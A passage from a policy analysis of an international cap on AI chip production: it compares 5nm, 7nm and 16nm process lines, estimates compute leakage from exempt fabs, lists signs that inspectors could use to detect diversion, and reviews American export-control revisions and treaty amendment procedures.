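The American thresholds are reasonable for their purpose, which is to keep a rival from getting chips close to the best available. A V100 falls far short of those chips. But a cap limits the world's total AI compute, and eight V100s add as much to that total as one H100.

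### Thresholds for a production cap

A cap needs lower performance thresholds than the American ones, but no single number separates the chips in the table correctly. The gaming chip has a higher TPP and a higher performance density than the V100, so a threshold on either measure that covers the V100 would also cover the gaming chip. Performance density barely distinguishes the V100 from the car chip.

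HBM separates the V100 from both, but it fails in other cases. Groq's processor has none, while Broadcom's Jericho2, a 16nm chip for network routers, uses HBM to store data in transit. A combined test does better:

*A chip counts against the cap if its TPP is at least 3,000, or if its TPP is at least 700 and its package contains HBM or bonded memory.*

This test counts the V100, the A100, the H100 and Groq's processor, and exempts the car chip, the router chip and the RTX 3090. The two numbers are only illustrative, because they were fitted to a handful of known chips. The test would also count some civilian products, such as Nvidia's 5nm-class RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of about 5,300.

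Exempting the RTX 3090 would leave its computing power outside the cap. A wafer of these chips supplies about eight H100-equivalents at peak speed, or about four in the more precise mode that developers usually use for training, compared with five for a wafer of V100s. Nvidia also uses the same die in the A40, a data-centre card. American rules treat the two cards differently because they exempt weaker chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but a fab cannot tell from the die which card it will go into.

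The cluster threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues would close part of this gap. Monitoring would begin when a cluster exceeded either the computing power of 16 H100s or their total memory of 1,280 gigabytes. An RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes, so a cluster of 54 would exceed the memory threshold. Inspectors could then find exempt gaming cards in data centres, although the cap would not limit how many of these cards factories made.

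### Designs that blur the categories

Scher and colleagues say that AI chips are easy to recognise today, but they expect designs to change and admit that no bright line exists. The chips in the table support both the claim and the admission. An H100 is easy to tell from a car chip, but the V100 and the gaming card already overlap, even though neither was designed to evade a cap.

Small dies are the most obvious weakness. Cutting an A100 in half would give two chips, each with 27 billion transistors and a TPP of about 2,500. Both would overcome the foundry presumption, but their performance density would still put them in the strictest category. Cutting it into quarters would bring each chip's TPP down to about 1,250, below every American threshold. The combined count would catch the four quarters if they shared a package, but they would escape in separate packages, though with slower connections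 and higher power use. The combined test above would still count any quarter with HBM.

Designers could instead leave out HBM if they accepted slower memory or, like Groq, used much more silicon. A chip without HBM could still be useful for running small models, or as one of thousands of chips, each with a TPP just under 3,000.

Chips with mixed uses are harder to deal with because their AI circuits have a legitimate purpose. The matrix circuits in phones, laptops and cars could also take up a growing share of the die. Counting TPP against the quota instead of whole chips would avoid an abrupt change at a threshold. But a million of Tesla's car chips would then use up about 37,000 H100-equivalents of the quota, so ordinary products would still need an exemption.

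These weaknesses matter less if inspectors look at whole orders as well as single chips. Making 10,000 H100-equivalents from quarter-size A100s would take only about 500 wafers, which a large fab could process in a day. But it would also take about 127,000 identical packages, each with at least one stack of HBM. A packaging plant would be very unlikely to mistake an order that size for a prototype run, and the memory maker would have its own record of the HBM sale.

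Inspectors could therefore compare the fab's count of dies for each design with the packager's count of finished chips and the memory maker's delivery records. A large order for a supposedly civilian chip should also lead to a product that people can buy. If 127,000 packaged chips went to a company that sold no phones, cars or routers, inspectors could ask to see where the chips were.

The same audit works less well for gaming cards, because Nvidia can sell millions of them to real customers. A buyer could collect thousands through ordinary shops, and neither the fab nor the packager would see anything unusual. For those chips, an agreement would have to rely on sales records and on finding any clusters built from them.

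## Comparing the three lines in a worked example

How much leakage an agreement can tolerate depends on what governments want from the cap. They might want to prevent a single prohibited training run, slow the growth of the world's AI compute, or limit what a party could build after leaving.

### Preventing one prohibited run

Scher and colleagues propose limiting training runs to 10²⁴ operations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 29,000 days to reach that limit, so 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in about a month. At the middle estimates of two, nine and 20 H100-equivalents per wafer, making 1,000 of them would require about 500 wafers at 28nm, 110 at 12nm or 50 at 7nm. Lines at 5nm, 7nm and 16nm all exempt 28nm, and a large 28nm fab processes 500 wafers in less than a day.

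A state could also use chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. If 1% of those 3.4 million were hidden, and each was as fast as an H100, the hidden chips could complete the run in a day. A cap on production does not affect chips that have already been made, so governments that want to stop a run of 10²⁴ operations have to find them and track new ones, whatever process they come from.

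The line matters more if the prohibited run is very large, though even then it only delays the run. The biggest runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to keep 146,000 H100-equivalents busy for 100 days. With 10,000 exempt wafers a month, a state could make that much computing capacity in about three weeks at 7nm, seven weeks at 12nm or seven months at 28nm.

### World stock and annual production

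To judge a cap meant to slow growth, negotiators need to know how much compute exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Perhaps only 16 million of these were running, because new chips take months to install. The number of chips sold also happened to be about 20 million, since weaker chips, such as Google's older TPUs, offset stronger ones, such as Nvidia's B200, which counts as 2.5 H100s.

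Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 9.7 million H100-equivalents for the first three quarters of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million in the fourth quarter, 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The total is therefore 4.5 million for the quarter and about 14 million for the year.

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which puts it near 31 million H100-equivalents. Quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, the world would add roughly 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and have about 55 million by the end of the year.

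These totals are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It also defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. The two definitions agree for most current chips, but a V100 counts for only a quarter as much under the 8-bit one.

The worked example uses caps of 10 million and 2 million H100-equivalents a year, which are about 29% and 6% of 2026 production. If chips last six years, replacing worn-out ones in a stock of 55 million takes about 9 million a year. The looser cap would therefore hold the stock roughly steady, and the stricter one would eventually shrink it.

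### How much leakage to tolerate

For a cap meant to slow growth, leakage of a tenth of the cap is a reasonable tolerance. Ignoring retirements, a cap of 10 million would let a stock of 55 million grow by 18% in the first year, and leakage of a tenth would raise that to 20%. Leakage as large as the cap would double the growth rate from 18% to 36%.

If the concern is a party that leaves, the tolerance should be an absolute amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading AI developers each used between 0.6 million (SpaceXAI) and 1.7 million (OpenAI) H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With 1 million, a developer could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time. A party that stockpiled 600,000 outside the quota would have as many as a leading AI company used at the end of 2025. Stockpiling that many over three years would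 take 200,000 a year, also a tenth of the stricter cap.

This would be a demanding standard. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. A treaty should do better than those controls because its inspectors could enter fabs, but a tolerance near zero is unrealistic.

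### Ten thousand wafers a month

Suppose fabs switch 10,000 exempt wafers a month to AI chips. The table shows the result for existing designs and for the middle estimates, which allow for better designs on old processes.

| Process and chip | H100-equivalents per year | Share of a 2 million cap | Share of a 10 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm, TPU adapted for training (middle estimate) | 0.24 million | 12% | 2% |
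| 12nm, V100 | 0.57 million | 29% | 6% |
| 12nm, middle estimate | 1.1 million | 54% | 11% |
| 7nm, A100 | 1.4 million | 70% | 14% |
| 7nm, middle estimate | 2.4 million | 120% | 24% |

Turning the calculation around gives the smallest cap that a line can support:

*smallest workable cap = exempt wafers per month × 12 × H100-equivalents per wafer ÷ tolerance*

A tighter cap has to start at an older process. With a tolerance of 10% and the middle estimates, the smallest workable cap is 24 million H100-equivalents a year if the 10,000 wafers are at 7nm, 11 million if they are at 12nm and 2.4 million if they are at 28nm. A 5nm line exempts 7nm, so it works only for caps of 24 million or more. A 7nm line works for caps down to about 11 million, and a 16nm line works for caps down to 2.4 million.

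### Diverting a tenth of exempt capacity

Ten thousand wafers a month is a small programme. AI chips already take 12% to 17% of the wafers at 5nm-class and finer, and AI companies can outbid most other buyers. They would also have good reason to, because demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the supply of compute (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). A more realistic test is to assume they take a tenth of the wafers from every exempt process.

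| Process | Capacity (wafers per month) | Diverted to AI | H100-equivalents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm-class | 400,000 | 40,000 | 9.6 million |
| 16/14/12nm | 400,000 | 40,000 | 4.3 million |
| 28nm | 500,000 (assumed) | 50,000 | 1.2 million |

A 5nm line exempts all three rows and leaks about 15 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with 5.5 million for a 7nm line and 1.2 million for a 16nm line. Under a cap of 10 million, only the 16nm line comes close to limiting leakage to a tenth of the cap, and it still leaks 12%. Under a cap of 2 million, it leaks 60%. The 28nm capacity figure is the weakest input because no reliable world total exists.

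Leakage would take time to reach these levels. Companies would have to design new chips, which took Google 15 months for its first TPU, and fabs would have to let existing civilian contracts run out. But a delay of one or two years is not enough for a cap meant to last ten.

Controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could reduce leakage further. At 12nm, the diverted wafers would yield about 18 million large chips a year. With four stacks of HBM each, as on the V100, these chips would need 73 million stacks. Nvidia's entire 2026 output would need about 80 million if it consisted only of B200s, which use eight stacks each. An agreement that controlled HBM deliveries could therefore stop most of this 12nm production. It would not stop chips like Groq's, which need no HBM but are poorly suited to training.

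Electricity is a weaker barrier to using exempt chips than their power needs suggest. Including servers and cooling, modern designs would need about 2.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at 7nm and 3.5 at 12nm, while 28nm chips would need at least 7. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 needs 475 watts per H100-equivalent, or about 1 kilowatt with overheads. A year's leakage under a 7nm line would draw about 24 gigawatts, but cutting production from 35 million to 10 million H100-equivalents would leave a similar amount of planned supply without chips to use it. Data centre owners who had already paid for that power would look for exempt chips to install.

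If the fabs making the 50,000 diverted 28nm wafers secretly switched to 7nm without buying scanners, they would process only about 10,000 wafers a month, but those would still supply 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year, double the 28nm figure. A 7nm or 16nm line would prohibit this conversion, while a 5nm line would let a government do it openly in every fab it had. If China met its target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month and had enough memory, it could make about 14 million H100-equivalents a year at the per-wafer rate of Huawei's current chips.

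### What a party could build after leaving

A party planning to leave could stockpile exempt chips first. Over three years, 10,000 wafers a month would give it 0.7 million H100-equivalents at 28nm, 3.2 million at 12nm or 7.2 million at 7nm. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's current supply at about 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), some of which is rented abroad and would probably disappear if China left. A 7nm line would let China double its supply with 12nm wafers alone, while a 16nm line would let it add about a quarter with 28nm wafers.

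None of the three lines stops capped fabs from making more AI chips once a country leaves the agreement. If the cap applies only to AI chips, SMIC could fill its 7nm capacity with phone processors and switch to AI chips on the day China left. The first wafers would be finished three months later. By the end of the sixth month, a fab network making 40,000 wafers a month would have supplied about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A fab conversion begun on the same day would have produced almost nothing by then. To guard against departures, an agreement therefore has to limit total capacity on fine processes, or stocks of HBM, as well as AI chips.

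The United States would not need new chips. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China. If the end-2026 stock is divided the same way, the United States would have about 40 million H100-equivalents and China about 5.5 million. Chinese negotiators may well see that gap as a bigger danger than leakage, and ask for limits on existing chips in return for accepting a line that covers their fabs.

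### The three lines side by side

The leakage figures in this table assume that AI companies take a tenth of each exempt process. The last three rows depend on whether the cap covers all wafers or only AI chips.

| | 5nm line | 7nm line | 16nm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best exempt process | 7nm-class | 16/14/12nm | 28nm |
| Leakage per year (H100-equivalents) | 15 million | 5.5 million | 1.2 million |
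| Share of a 10 million cap | 151% | 55% | 12% |
| Power per H100-equivalent on that process | 2.2 kW | 3.5 kW | at least 7 kW |
| Sites to inspect | 9 | 14–16 | 21–23 |
| How inspectors recognise a capped wafer | Density, with a margin of about 4% | Density, with a margin of about 12% | Fins, visible under a microscope |
| Fastest conversion across the line | Needs EUV, except in China | 6–12 months | 1–2 years |
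| Countries with covered sites | Taiwan, South Korea, US, Ireland | Adds China and Israel | Adds Japan; more sites in Taiwan, South Korea, the US and China |
| Civilian products at risk from a wafer cap | High-end phones, laptops, servers | Adds consoles and mid-range phones | Adds cars and cheap phones |
| Civilian wafers lost to AI companies under an AI-chip cap | Up to 130,000 a month | Up to 90,000 a month | Up to 50,000 a month |
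| Who mainly loses those wafers | Buyers of 7nm, 12nm and 28nm chips | Buyers of 12nm and 28nm chips | Buyers of 28nm chips |

The last two rows show that extending a cap to 16nm hurts carmakers and buyers of cheap phones if the cap covers all wafers, but protects them if it covers only AI chips. It protects them because AI companies can no longer escape the quota by buying 12nm wafers. So a government should prefer 16nm if it trusts its test for telling AI chips from other chips, and a finer line if it is unsure.

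TSMC would lose substantial revenue under any of the three lines. AI chips bring in about a third of its revenue (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). Cutting AI production from 35 million to 10 million H100-equivalents would reduce its revenue by almost a quarter if prices and other orders stayed the same. The choice of line has very little effect on this loss, because almost all of those chips are made on 5nm-class or finer processes.

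### Which assumptions matter most

A 16nm line always leaks least, because everything it exempts is also exempt under the other two. Negotiators would normally want the finest line that keeps leakage within their tolerance, since it covers the fewest fabs. The next table changes one assumption at a time. With a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents a year and a tolerance of a tenth, a line passes if it leaks no more than 1 million a year.

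| Assumption | 5nm line | 7nm line | 16nm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of exempt wafers diverted, middle estimates | 15.1 million | 5.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Only 2% of exempt wafers diverted | 3.0 million | 1.1 million | 0.2 million |
| Existing designs only (A100, V100, K80) | 8.0 million | 2.4 million | 0.1 million |
| 12nm chips as good as the simulated Galileo | 23.8 million | 14.2 million | 1.2 million |
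| 28nm chips as good as the middle estimate for 12nm | 19.3 million | 9.7 million | 5.4 million |
| Diverted 28nm capacity converted to 7nm | 16.3 million | 6.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Only 5 gigawatts available for exempt chips | 2.3 million | 1.4 million | 0.7 million |

The share of wafers that AI companies divert matters most. At 2%, a 7nm line almost passes, and having fewer sites to inspect becomes an advantage. Governments could help keep the share low by taxing exempt AI chips, refusing power connections to data centres that use them, or restricting HBM deliveries. If HBM controls worked, a 7nm line would probably be enough for a cap aimed at training, because most of the exempt chips would be good only for running models.

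Better designs at 12nm would weaken the case for a 7nm line. If Galileo performed as simulated, a 12nm wafer would supply more H100-equivalents than the middle estimate for a 7nm wafer, and the 7nm line would leak 14 million H100-equivalents. A comparable advance at 28nm would weaken the case for the 16nm line. Such an advance seems less likely because planar transistors use much more power, but bonding memory directly to the logic could narrow the gap.

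The unit of measurement can change the result too. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes Epoch AI's index of how many requests a chip can serve when running AI agents. The test assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, so memory size and speed strongly affect the score. Nvidia's GB300 is worth eight H200s on this index, but only about 2.5 in peak operations. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

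If the goal is to limit how many AI agents the world can run, the quota therefore understates the value of the chips it covers by a factor of about three. Leakage under a 7nm line would fall from 55% of the cap to about 17%, assuming the exempt chips had memory as good as an H200's. But the index comes from a model of the hardware. When Epoch AI checked it against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed.

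### The case for each line

A cap at **5nm** would cover nearly all of today's AI compute and require the least inspection of the three lines. Huawei, the only large designer whose chips it would exempt, supplied about 0.5 million H100-equivalents in 2025, less than 4% of the total. A government that wanted a loose cap in place within a year, before China's 7nm output grows, could reasonably start with this line.

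But the 4% comes from a market where anyone outside China could buy better chips from TSMC. Once a cap made those chips scarce, designers elsewhere would return to 7nm, which has about as much capacity as 16/14/12nm and more than twice the compute per wafer. The United States is also unlikely to sign an agreement that leaves China's output uncapped.

A **7nm** line would cover every AI chip that companies now mass-produce, including Huawei's, and would add only five to seven sites to the nine at 5nm. It would also leave the chips in most cars and cheap phones outside the cap, which matters if governments choose a wafer cap or their product test proves unreliable. Leakage could plausibly stay within a tenth if the cap is at least 20 million H100-equivalents, HBM controls are firm and there is some limit on power.

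The weakness of a 7nm line is that it leaves 12nm and 14nm chips uncapped. Companies could convert 14nm fabs quickly, and a modern 12nm chip would be good enough to attract AI companies as soon as the cap began to bind. A 7nm line therefore depends on other controls that have to work from the start, and inspectors would have little time to respond if those controls failed.

The **16nm line** marks the largest drop in compute per wafer of the three boundaries, a factor of four or five between 12nm and 28nm. It is also the easiest to check, and crossing it takes at least a year. For caps much below 10 million H100-equivalents a year, no line at a smaller node keeps leakage close to a tenth of the cap unless HBM or power controls prevent most of the leakage.

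The objection is that almost none of the wafers made at 16/14/12nm are for AI, so this line makes sense only for an AI-chip cap with a stricter product test than the American transistor count. China would probably also want something in exchange for limits on its 14nm chips.

### A cap in tiers

An agreement could apply different rules on either side of 7nm. It could set a strict limit on the finest processes, a narrower one on those in the middle, and no limit at 28nm, where it would still require reports on AI chips.

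| Processes | Limit | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5nm-class and finer | Quota on AI chips, plus a ceiling on all wafers at about today's capacity | 9 |
| 7nm-class to 16/14nm | Quota on AI chips only | 12–14 more |
| 20nm to 28nm | No quota; fabs register and report any AI chips | 11–12 more |

AI chips made at 16/14nm or on any newer process would count toward a single quota, measured in H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent made at 12nm would use as much of the quota as one made at 3nm but need more than three times the electricity, so few companies would use their quota on 12nm chips. Carmakers and phone makers would then face little competition for 12nm wafers.

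The tiers would also make measurement errors matter less at the boundary that is hardest to measure. With a plain 5nm line, a 4% error in density could decide whether SMIC's entire output was capped or uncapped. With tiers, SMIC's AI chips would count towards the quota either way, and any dispute would be only about the ceiling on wafers. A chip would escape the quota only by moving to a planar process, which is the easiest change for inspectors to check.

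The design limits leakage about as well as a 16nm line on AI chips. In the example, it brings 13.9 million H100-equivalents of possible production at 7nm to 16nm under the quota. If 2% of that still escaped, perhaps as gaming cards that buyers later collected into clusters, it would add about 0.3 million to the 1.2 million from 28nm, for a total of 1.5 million, or 15% of a 10 million cap. Governments could learn the size of the 28nm share from reporting, but reporting would not reduce it.

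With a cap of 2 million, the current design fails because leakage at 28nm alone could reach 60% of the quota. Governments could extend the AI-chip quota to 28nm. Civilian buyers would lose little, because almost no 28nm wafers go to AI today, but inspectors would have to check samples at every site in the table.

Inspection could take fewer people than under a uniform 16nm line. Keeping 30 inspectors at each 5nm-class site, 15 at each site in the middle group and five at each 28nm site would take 505 to 540 people, compared with 630 to 690 if every site down to 16nm had 30. However, 15 may be too few at fabs that run capped and exempt processes side by side, and SMIC's 7nm fabs would probably need the full 30.

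The ceiling on wafers, which is meant to limit what a party could build after leaving the agreement, would cause the hardest argument. Phone makers would not lose wafers at first, because cutting AI chips to 10 million H100-equivalents would free about 60,000 wafers a month for them. But the ceiling would bind only Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Ireland. China could build its planned capacity of 100,000 wafers a month at 7nm, use it for phones, and have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents within six months of leaving if it had stockpiled enough memory. Washington would therefore want the ceiling to start at 7nm, and Beijing would probably accept that only if the ceiling left its fabs room to grow.

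## Detecting that the line is failing and moving it

The leakage estimates depend mostly on how many exempt wafers AI companies would divert, and nobody can measure that before a cap takes effect. Once it does, inspectors can look for signs of diversion at equipment makers, fabs, memory companies and data centres. Some of these signs would appear a year or more before the chips were in use.

### Signs that exempt fabs are filling the gap

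The table lists the signs in roughly the order in which they would appear.

| Sign | Where to find it | Possible innocent explanation | How an inspector could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| More scanners than the declared products need | Equipment makers' sales records | Expansion, or buying ahead of new export controls | Check whether the machines are installed and what else the fab has bought |
| Orders for very large dies at an exempt node | Mask orders and fab logs | Network or programmable chips | Look in the layout for matrix circuits and HBM contacts |
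| Rising prices for exempt wafers | Contracts and company accounts | A general shortage | Compare prices at 12nm and 40nm, and see who is paying more |
| More HBM or advanced packaging than the quota needs | Memory makers' and packagers' records | Spare stock, or network chips that use HBM | Match deliveries to finished chips |
| More power than the declared compute explains | Electricity meters | Old chips, cooling in hot weather, ordinary servers | Count the chips and meter them separately |

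Scanner purchases give the earliest warning. A fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month at 28nm, with 8 immersion exposures per wafer, needs 320,000 exposures a month. One scanner can make about 150,000, so three are enough. If the fab owned ten, the other seven could make about 26,000 wafers a month at 7nm. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that Chinese firms can stockpile equipment while officials are still writing new controls. Stockpiling would explain extra scanners in storage, but not scanners installed alongside extra etching and deposition machines.

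Prices are the weakest sign that the line is failing, because they can rise without a cap, as SMIC's wafer prices did in 2026. The gap between 12nm and 40nm prices is a better indicator, because a general shortage would raise both, while AI companies would bid mainly for 12nm.

HBM records can reveal small leaks. Filling a quota of 10 million H100-equivalents with Nvidia B200s would take 4 million processors and 32 million HBM stacks. If memory makers delivered 36 million stacks, the extra 4 million could equip a million V100-type chips, which would supply about 126,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.3% of the cap. Some extra stacks will be ones that packagers ruined or kept in reserve, but they could show those to inspectors.

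Designers can avoid some of these signs. They could split a large chip into several small dies and join them in one package, a workaround that the Congressional Research Service describes for mature-node chips. Inspectors would then find the best evidence at the packaging plant. A chip like Groq's needs no HBM, so inspectors would have to rely on its large die and the electricity bill.

A data centre that declares 10,000 H100-equivalents of B200s should draw about 10 megawatts. If it drew 30 megawatts, the extra 20 could power another 5,700 H100-equivalents of modern 12nm chips. The extra power could also be running ordinary servers, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want countries to avoid putting AI chips and other computers in the same declared facility.

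### Why a fixed line ages

A line that works in its first year will gradually let through more AI capability, even if exempt fabs don't increase their wafer output, mainly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues set their limit on training runs at a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, partly to allow for these improvements.

Moving the line from 7nm to 16nm cuts the output of the best exempt wafer from about nine H100-equivalents to two, a factor of 4.5. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year, they would offset that reduction in a little over two years.

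Chip designs for old processes will improve too, especially once a cap makes them worth paying for. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods, on more efficient AI chips and on ways of making them. That could considerably slow the rate at which the line goes out of date, but designers could still use ideas that are already public, such as bonded memory. China's new 28nm fabs will also add to the wafers that someone could divert or convert to AI chip production.

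### Four years of American revisions

American export controls are the best record of how often such thresholds need changing.

| Date | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips and on equipment for 16/14nm logic | China's use of advanced chips for weapons and surveillance |
| October 2023 | New performance tests; controls on more countries | Chips that Nvidia had modified for China; purchases through foreign subsidiaries |
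| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and on more chipmaking tools | Workarounds, including memory chips adjusted to fall below the 2022 limits |
| January 2025 | Foundries must presume that advanced logic chips are for AI; a worldwide licensing plan, withdrawn in May | Huawei's use of other companies to order from TSMC; Chinese access through third countries |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | The chip's usefulness for running models |
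| August 2025 | H20 sales approved for 15% of the proceeds | Talks with Nvidia and China |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the H200 class | A wish to keep American chips in the Chinese market |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access; fewer ways for foundry customers to overcome the presumption | Chinese use of data centres abroad and of shell companies |

The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with chip-to-chip connections of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the connections to 400 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.

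In 2023 officials dropped connection speed as a criterion, the National Law Review reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added performance density instead. The Bureau corrected and clarified its 2023 rules in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

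Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, which suited it to running models. Nvidia responded to each rule within weeks, while the government took a year to close the first gap and about 18 months to close the second.

A political decision then loosened the thresholds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, JD Supra reported. The resulting rule in the Federal Register covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials now consider licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the change by saying that controls should evolve with technology, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China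 and Macau*.

Through all of this, the Bureau kept the boundary for logic at 16/14nm, which suggests that a treaty would have to revise its product test much more often than its process line. Keeping the boundary in place doesn't prove that it worked, since SMIC was already selling 7nm chips when the first rule came out.

### The sliding scale and the case for stable rules

Before 2022, American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead of China, so the limits could move as technology advanced. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, replaced this "sliding scale" with the goal of keeping as large a lead as possible.

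Triolo, a partner at a consultancy, argues for returning to a sliding scale in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He points out that leading chipmakers had already reached 7nm and 5nm when the government set its boundary at 16/14nm. The essay proposes moving the boundary to 3nm or 2nm, reviewing thresholds regularly and setting up a standing panel of industry experts. It also argues that broad controls have pushed China to develop its own chips and tools. The Center's introduction calls these questions contested and notes that supporters consider tighter controls prudent even at a high economic cost.

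Regular reviews and an expert panel would suit a production cap, but moving the line to newer nodes would not, because chips made on older nodes still add to the total that the cap limits. For example, a 3nm line would exempt the 5nm-class processes used to make the H100 and B200. The line would normally have to move to older nodes as algorithms and chip designs for those nodes improve.

The chip industry's main complaint is about unpredictability. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association told the government that foreign customers were avoiding American parts, even where no rule applied, because they feared delays from current or future controls. It asked officials to consult companies and publish proposed rules before making them final. It also wanted the government to lift outdated controls, so it was not asking for fixed thresholds.

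Customers could not escape a worldwide cap by switching suppliers, but uncertainty about the line would still discourage investment. A company deciding whether to build a 12nm fab needs to know what it will be allowed to sell from that fab for ten years or more.

Advance notice helps companies plan, but also lets them stockpile. When companies asked for longer notice in 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and components. A cap would have the same problem. If governments gave a year's notice before moving the line from 7nm to 16nm, AI companies using 40,000 wafers a month at 12nm would gain 4.3 million H100-equivalents before the new line applied. Governments could prevent this by counting AI chips towards the quota from the day of the announcement and giving advance notice only for limits on ordinary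 wafers.

### How an agreement could move the line

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body can propose new technical definitions, including those for chip production, but any member of the Executive Council can veto them. Amendments to the main text need the agreement of every Council member. A conference would review the treaty every three years, though according to the notes to the draft, this interval may have to be shorter.

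The draft also has an emergency procedure that lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately for thirty days, after which the Council has to approve the changes. The procedure covers training thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research, but not chip production.

With a 7nm line, three years is too long to wait for the first conference. At the leakage estimated for a tenth of exempt wafers, 16.5 million H100-equivalents could escape the cap by then. An annual review would suit gradual changes, such as better algorithms. Negotiators could deal with new chip designs by extending the thirty-day procedure to the product test. While the Council decided, a temporary order could hold finished chips in storage without interrupting wafer production, which takes three months.

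The veto is a more serious obstacle, because the country that gains most from exempt production would have the most reason to use it. Negotiators could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on an automatic trigger. For example, the AI-chip quota could extend to the next older process if exempt AI chips exceeded a tenth of the cap over 12 months. The Council would then need consensus to stop the change, so no country could block it alone.

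With a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, the trigger would be 1 million, or about 9,300 wafers a month at 12nm. Perhaps 8,000 wafers a month at 16/14/12nm already go to AI chips, so negotiators should count those chips before choosing the trigger. Otherwise the line might move in the first year for no good reason.

A country could also set off the trigger on purpose. For instance, American companies could order enough 12nm AI chips from TSMC to bring China's 14nm fabs under the quota. Counting each country's exempt production separately would make that harder.

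Automatic triggers work best for limits on AI chips, because those limits have little effect on civilian buyers. Limits on all wafers affect phone makers and carmakers, and countries would dispute their national shares, so governments would probably insist on negotiating each change to those limits.

### Fabs that already exist

If an AI-chip quota moves from 7nm to 16nm, most owners of 12nm fabs lose very little, because only 1–2% of their wafers go to AI. Inspectors could let fabs finish any AI wafers already in production, and count them towards the quota.

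A limit on all wafers is harder on owners, who may have borrowed billions to build a fab that was exempt at the time. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is due to start making 16/12nm chips at the end of 2027. If the line moved to 16nm before then, the agreement could let the fab reach its planned output but not exceed it. Existing fabs could keep their current output but not increase it. These allowances should not cover AI chips, because the protected fabs would then become the obvious place to make them.

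The cut-off should be the day someone formally proposes the change, since a later date would give companies time to start new projects. To qualify, an owner could show binding equipment orders, which are harder to fake than a building permit.

An annex should name each protected fab, its processes and its permitted output. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed the warships to be scrapped by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) records that chip companies asked for a similar list of Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The Bureau replied that it preferred lists where possible, but that companies would still have to check unlisted buyers. A treaty body could compile a more complete list, because its members would have to declare their fabs.

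American experience also suggests deciding from the start how long an exemption will last. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest Korean memory makers, had standing permission to import American equipment for their fabs in China. In September 2025 the US government announced that this permission would expire at the end of the year. Triolo reports that by January officials had put a temporary replacement in place because the companies needed to expand.

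### When to relax a line

Governments should consider moving a line back to a newer node if it burdens ordinary production without reducing AI compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security did something similar in 2023, when it dropped a control on one type of metal-coating machine. A company had pointed out that fabs had used such machines for more than a decade to make chips at nodes like 65nm.

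Relaxing the line too far is hard to undo. AI chips last about six years, and tightening the line again would not remove the ones that fabs had made in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to tighten the line quickly but relax it slowly, and only with the agreement of every Council member.

Evidence for relaxing the line is also easy to misread. If few companies make 12nm AI chips under a 16nm line, the quota may be the reason, and production could rise as soon as 12nm became exempt. Governments could test this by first allowing 100,000 H100-equivalents a year at 12nm outside the quota. If companies used up the allowance within a few months, the line should stay at 16nm.
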